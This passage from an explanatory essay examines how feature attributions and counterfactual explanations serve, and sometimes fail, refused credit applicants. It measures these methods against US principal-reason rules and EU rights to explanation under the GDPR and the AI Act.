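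*Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) applies direct querying to credit decisions. A feature's responsiveness score is the share of possible changes to it that would turn a refusal into an approval. In one example, a 24-year-old has three loans and no guarantor. The model would approve her if she had two loans or none, but not if she had one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Finding a guarantor would always work, so that feature scores 1. Her age scores 0 because she can't change it. The method also accounts for changes that must happen together. For example, an applicant who adds five years to an account's history also gets five years older.

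In the loan model, B's low income has a responsiveness score of 1. Both of A's features score 0, because A would have to change both. Cheon and colleagues note that when every feature scores 0, the bank still has to find out whether changing several features together would work or whether nothing would.

They compared these scores with SHAP and LIME on three public credit datasets. For each refused applicant, they took the four features with the largest attributions and checked whether changing any one of them could win approval. These are the results for logistic regression:

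| Dataset | Could win approval by changing one feature | SHAP's top four include such a feature | LIME's top four include such a feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 41.0% | 22.7% | 7.3% |
| German credit | 74.2% | 0.0% | 8.3% |
| GiveMeCredit | 72.4% | 53.2% | 34.5% |

The first column is the upper limit for any list of single features, because the other refused applicants had to change several features or had no way to win approval. In HELOC, which contains 5,842 applicants, 22.2% of those refused had no way to win approval. SHAP therefore named a useful feature for just over half of the HELOC applicants whom a single-feature list could have helped, nearly three quarters of those in GiveMeCredit, and none of those in the German data.

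Some of these failures occurred because SHAP ranked features that people can't change, such as age. Leaving those out raised SHAP's results to 29.7%, 34.9% and 66.9%, which are still below the limits in the first column. Logistic regression is a weighted sum converted into a probability, so it is close to the linear case, which the impossibility theorem doesn't cover. The theorem therefore isn't the only obstacle to recourse. Someone may be able to work out from an attribution which way to move a feature, but still not learn whether any feasible change is large enough to cross the cut-off.

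With more complex models, the direction in which a feature must change to reverse a decision can be surprising too. Cheon and colleagues trained a model made of many decision trees on the GiveMeCredit data. One refused applicant was using 99% of her available credit. The model would have approved her if she had cut this to 66%, but not if she had cut it to 55%. Another applicant had a monthly income of 4,100 and would have been approved only if it fell by at least 581. A model trained on real data can therefore behave as oddly as the two invented savings models in the table above. SHAP listed income among the top four features in 48.1% of its explanations for this model, but a change in income alone could have reversed the decision in only a fifth of those cases.

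Changing one feature at a time can also miss real effects. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* found that deleting a signal inside a language model seemed to spread the effect over many features, each of which changed too little to detect. It warns against treating a test that finds no effect as evidence that no feature has one. The study covers only one model and one task, but applicant A shows the same problem on a small scale.

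### What a zero shows

People may be most inclined to trust an attribution of zero, because it looks like proof that a feature didn't matter. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which Liu and colleagues concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values close to zero had no effect on a measure of patients' survival.

*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) examines what a score of zero shows on many importance measures. It first defines several ways a feature could be irrelevant. A model may ignore the feature everywhere or only near one case. The feature may be statistically unrelated to the outcome, add nothing to the accuracy of predictions, or have no causal effect. A feature can be irrelevant in one of these senses but not in another. For example, when one feature is an exact copy of another, a model may use both although either would be enough for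 its predictions.

If a model ignores a feature everywhere, the feature's marginal attribution is zero. Raskutti and colleagues stress that a zero attribution doesn't mean the model ignores the feature, because a Shapley value averages contributions that can be positive for some groups of features and negative for others. Suppose a bank's model gives applicants without a steady job a score of 50, or 80 if they have a guarantor, and gives applicants with a steady job a score of 60, or 50 if they have a guarantor. All four combinations are equally common. For an applicant who has both, the guarantor adds 5 points when it is counted before the job and subtracts 5 when it is counted after, so its attribution is zero. Without the guarantor, she would have scored 60 instead of 50, and the bank would have approved her.

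Raskutti and colleagues don't claim that such cancellation is common, and they know of no general condition that rules it out. Integrated gradients has the same problem, because positive and negative slopes along its path can cancel. Plain gradients can be zero for a different reason. When Raskutti and colleagues explained how a network recognised handwritten digits, the gradients were almost zero for the pictures it classified most confidently, although the network obviously depended on the pixels.

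MinShap uses a feature's smallest contribution to any group of features instead of the average, so contributions can't cancel out. But in simulations where features affected the outcome only in pairs, it gave every feature a score of zero, because no feature contributed anything without its partner.

A feature can also get zero because of the choice of baseline. Sarpong and Commey state Lundberg and Lee's missingness condition so that any feature whose value equals its baseline value gets zero. For this reason, the approved loan applicant's income got zero in the earlier comparison with someone who also had a high income, even though losing that income would cut the applicant's score from 80 to 40.

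### What the sign and size show

A nonzero exact marginal attribution shows that the model responds to the feature for at least one combination of inputs. That combination may not be the applicant's own, as B's +5 for a steady job illustrates. A nonzero conditional attribution doesn't show that the model responds to the feature at all.

The sign of a feature's Shapley value shows whether switching the feature from its baseline value to the applicant's raises or lowers the output on average, over all the orders in which features can be switched. To tell from the sign which way to change the feature, the reader must also know whether the applicant's value is above or below the baseline and how the model behaves between the two.

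The size of an attribution is harder to interpret when features are correlated, because retraining the model can change which of them gets the longer bar. For models that add up many trees, Caraker and colleagues derive a ratio of 1/(1 − ρ²) between the attributions of two features with correlation ρ. At a correlation of 0.9, one attribution would be about five times the other. They adjusted the formula to fit their experiments, so the exact figure is less important than the general result that a much longer bar may reflect an accident of training.

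An attribution equals the effect of changing a feature when the reference case differs from the applicant in that feature alone. Completeness then gives that feature the whole difference in output, as with B's −40 for income relative to an approved applicant. A differs from that applicant in two features, so A's −20 for income can't be read as the effect of changing income alone.

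## Which contrast the law sets for refused applicants

If a bank can choose whom to compare an applicant with, it can influence which reasons she hears. In the United States, the rules on credit refusals describe two acceptable comparisons. European law gives applicants a right to an explanation but is less specific about the comparison.

### Principal reasons in the United States

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses an applicant must give her the specific principal reasons or tell her she can ask for them. Telling her that she failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes the official commentary on how to choose and word these reasons.

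According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons a lender gives must accurately describe factors it considered or scored, and it can't leave out a principal reason. No fixed number of reasons is required, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. It can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence", so she may not learn the direction of the effect.

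The commentary describes two ways to choose the reasons for a refusal based on a scoring system. In both, the lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with a group's average and reports the factors where she falls furthest below that average. The group is either applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark, or all applicants. Lenders may also use any other method that produces substantially similar results.

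The two groups are different contrast cases. One comparison explains why the bank refused an applicant rather than narrowly approving her, while the other explains why she scored less than the average applicant. They can give different reasons even for a very simple model. Suppose a bank adds up points for income (at most 40), time in the current job (at most 25) and repayment record (at most 30), and approves anyone with 60 or more. Applicant C has 40:

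| | Income | Time in job | Repayment record | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C's points | 10 | 12 | 18 | 40 |
| Average of those who just passed | 12 | 22 | 26 | 60 |
| Average of all applicants | 25 | 20 | 21 | 66 |
| **C compared with those who just passed** | −2 | −10 | −8 | −20 |
| **C compared with all applicants** | −15 | −8 | −3 | −26 |

Applicants who barely pass at this bank tend to make up for modest incomes with long job tenure and good repayment records. If the bank gives two reasons, they are "time in job" and "repayment record" under the first comparison, and "income" and "time in job" under the second. Income ranks last in the first comparison and first in the second. Either letter would follow a method the CFPB accepts.

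Because the model only adds up points, both rows of differences are also Shapley attributions with a marginal value function. The comparison with all applicants uses SHAP's usual baseline, while the comparison with those who just passed uses a chosen reference group, as Merrick and Taly recommend. So a Shapley attribution satisfies the American rule for a scorecard like this one.

A counterfactual explanation might leave out reasons that the law requires the bank to disclose. C needs 20 more points, but could gain at most 13 from time in the job and 12 from the repayment record. Income could add up to 30, so it is the only factor that could win approval by itself, yet it comes last in the comparison with people who just passed. If the bank told C only about income, it would omit the two main reasons under that comparison. Methods that search only for changes a person can make have a worse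 problem, because they leave out every factor the person can't change. The bank has to disclose such a factor if it was a principal reason for the refusal, even if it is useless as advice.

### Scores that don't add up

The commentary's two methods assume that each factor has its own points, but the factors in the loan model don't. A bank with such a model has to divide the score among the factors before it can compare an applicant's points with an average.

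Shapley values are one way to do this, and they give sensible reasons here. The applicants who barely passed have both features, so B's letter would list only income, while A's would list income and the job as equal reasons. But it is hard to say whether these results are "substantially similar" to those of the official methods, because nobody can apply those methods directly to this model.

The requirement to describe the factors actually scored rules out some attributions more clearly. A letter based on conditional values could list an input the model never uses, and one based on asymmetric values could leave out A's low income.

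The CFPB doesn't rely on a comparison with averages when a lender automatically refuses anyone with a certain negative factor, such as a declared bankruptcy. The lender must disclose that factor because it was enough for a refusal. Such a factor is close to Huang and Marques-Silva's idea of a feature that guarantees the prediction. If the bank treated a low income and the lack of a steady job as automatic grounds for refusal, it would have to tell A about both and wouldn't need to divide 40 points between them.

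The rules also separate the stages of a decision. If an applicant passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then refuses her, the reasons must come from the officer's review, even if the officer looked at factors that the model had already scored. A SHAP chart of her score would explain the stage she passed rather than the refusal. Similarly, a lender that relies on a credit report can't satisfy the rule just by listing what lowered her credit score. It has to give its own reasons for refusing her, which may differ from those factors.

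### Complex models and the withdrawn guidance

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (May 2022) says that creditors must give specific reasons even when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. According to the law firm WBK's summary, *CFPB Issues Circular Explaining the Adverse Action Notification Requirements*, this covered "black-box" models used in any aspect of the credit decision.

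The CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents, but the withdrawal didn't change the Act or Regulation B. Lenders must still give accurate and specific reasons for a refusal, and the commentary contains no exception for complex models. A lender that can't tell which factors led to a refusal therefore still has a legal problem, and a feature attribution solves it only if it identifies those factors correctly.

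### What counts as meaningful information in the European Union

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). In that case, a mobile operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month phone contract because the credit company Dun & Bradstreet had judged her insufficiently creditworthy in an automated assessment.

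Dun & Bradstreet sent CK a score and told her it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. An Austrian court found that this didn't let her understand how the company had arrived at the score. The information she received also suggested that her credit standing was very good, which didn't match the refusal.

The Vienna court that had to enforce this ruling appointed an expert, who wanted the company to disclose much more: CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the answer.

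The CJEU set a different standard. People have a right to a concise, intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this standard, and a company must give the explanation even if its calculations are complicated. The explanation has to let people understand which of their data the company used. Its main purpose is to let them respond to the decision and contest it.

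The CJEU added that the Vienna court could, for example, find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues had proposed. However, the CJEU said only that the national court "could" accept such an answer, so it didn't make counterfactuals compulsory.

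Under this standard, the bank could tell applicant B that it would have approved the loan if B's income had been high. This explanation is concise, true of the model and useful for contesting the decision if the bank recorded B's income wrongly. But it may not fully explain the principles applied, because it leaves out the steady job. The safest answer for both applicants would be the loan model's rule. Most models have no rule that short, so a bank using one of them would have to combine several counterfactuals with a description of the main factors.

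A SHAP chart alone would probably not be enough. It can help show which data the model used, but not how much changing that data would have altered the result. Applicant A's chart has two equal bars, from which the applicant would learn little more than CK did from hearing that her data had equal weight.

The ruling refers only to "a different result" and doesn't specify a reference group like the ones in the American commentary. For CK, a different result clearly meant getting the contract. A loan applicant might instead want to know why the bank didn't offer a smaller loan or a lower interest rate, and the same data could lead to a different answer to each question.

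The CJEU specified one contrast in CK's case. If the profile behind the refusal differed from the favourable score she received, Dun & Bradstreet must explain the difference. A chart of her attributions or a list of changes to her data might not explain it, because her data might have been the same in both calculations. The company might instead have to explain why it used two procedures.

Companies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. Under the judgment, a company that makes this objection must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria's general rule against access in such cases is therefore incompatible with the GDPR.

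### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds another right to an explanation. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the right applies when a company or public body bases a decision on output from certain high-risk AI systems, and the decision significantly affects a person in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Leaseurope, the leasing trade association, confirms that systems for evaluating people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

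The CJEU's judgment concerned decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 86 has no such condition, so it could also help an applicant whose loan officer looked at a score before refusing her. But Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from a federation of consumer organisations, concludes that the GDPR right takes priority where it applies, and argues that the CJEU's reasoning should guide the interpretation of Article 86.

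The date from which applicants can use this right is less clear. The 2026 amendment to the Act postponed much of the law on high-risk systems, but not Article 86. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the Act became generally applicable, and formally that date applies to Article 86 too. However, the rules that classify systems as high-risk apply to credit scoring only from 2 December 2027. Article 86 depends on that classification, so a lender could argue that the right has no effect before then.

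Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Act applies to companies using high-risk systems already in service before the new date only if the design of those systems changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. An applicant refused by a private bank in late 2026 would therefore be unwise to rely on Article 86, and would have a stronger claim under the GDPR if the decision was fully automated.

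A Shapley attribution or a counterfactual might help describe the main elements of a decision, but neither would satisfy Article 86 on its own. The bank must also explain the system's role, such as whether the score decided the application or a loan officer could overrule it, and that information isn't in the model. BEUC wants explanations to include more, including enough detail for people to recognise biased data or a lack of human oversight, and has called for official guidelines on what the article requires.

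### What lenders use

There is little public evidence on how lenders choose the reasons in their letters. A 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found that feature importance and Shapley values were the most common explanation methods among UK financial firms that used AI. But the survey also covered insurers and other firms that don't lend, and a firm may use SHAP to check a model without showing the results to customers.

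Attributions are useful to American lenders because a ranking of factors is easy to turn into a list of up to four principal reasons. Applicant C would then read "time in job" and "repayment record" without seeing the numbers or learning that the bank had compared her with people who just passed. Some companies have given people even less, as Dun & Bradstreet did in its reply to CK.

### What both kinds of explanation assume

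Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan argue in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020) that the American and the counterfactual approaches share a weakness. Both disclose only a few features, and both help an applicant only if certain assumptions about her life and the model are true.

One assumption is that a change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do. To gain points for income, Applicant C might have to change jobs, which would reduce her points for time in the job. If she gained 10 points for income but lost all 12 for time in the job, her score would fall from 40 to 38.

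Another assumption is that the data can show how changes in different features compare. The scorecard treats a point for income and a point for repayment record as equal, but earning them may take very different amounts of effort, and the effort varies from person to person. A counterfactual method that measures distance by how widely each feature varies in the data has the same problem. It may recommend a statistically small increase in income to someone who can't work longer hours because she cares for a relative.

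Barocas and colleagues add that people have to consider how a change would affect the rest of their lives. Giving up a training course to keep a steady job, for example, may help someone get a loan but hurt them elsewhere. Explanations also tend to assume that the model will stay the same, that more of a helpful change is always better, and that there are only two possible outcomes. But an applicant who spends a year improving her record may find that the bank has retrained its model, and Cheon and colleagues found that the applicant who benefited from cutting her credit use could cut it too far.

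A lender could ask each applicant what she can change. Barocas and colleagues see a paradox here, because the lender would have to learn a great deal about her private life to respect her freedom to choose. If it doesn't ask, it has to decide for her which features to mention, and it could choose ones that serve its own interests. Giving every applicant more options would reduce that power but also reveal more of the model.

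The argument seems stronger against counterfactuals, which state a change that would have worked, than against principal reasons, which only name what counted against the applicant. A bank that gives "length of residence" as a reason isn't advising applicants to stay at the same address, but they may well read it as advice, as some people did with Alex's SHAP chart. The American rules don't require the bank to say whether acting on it would change the decision.
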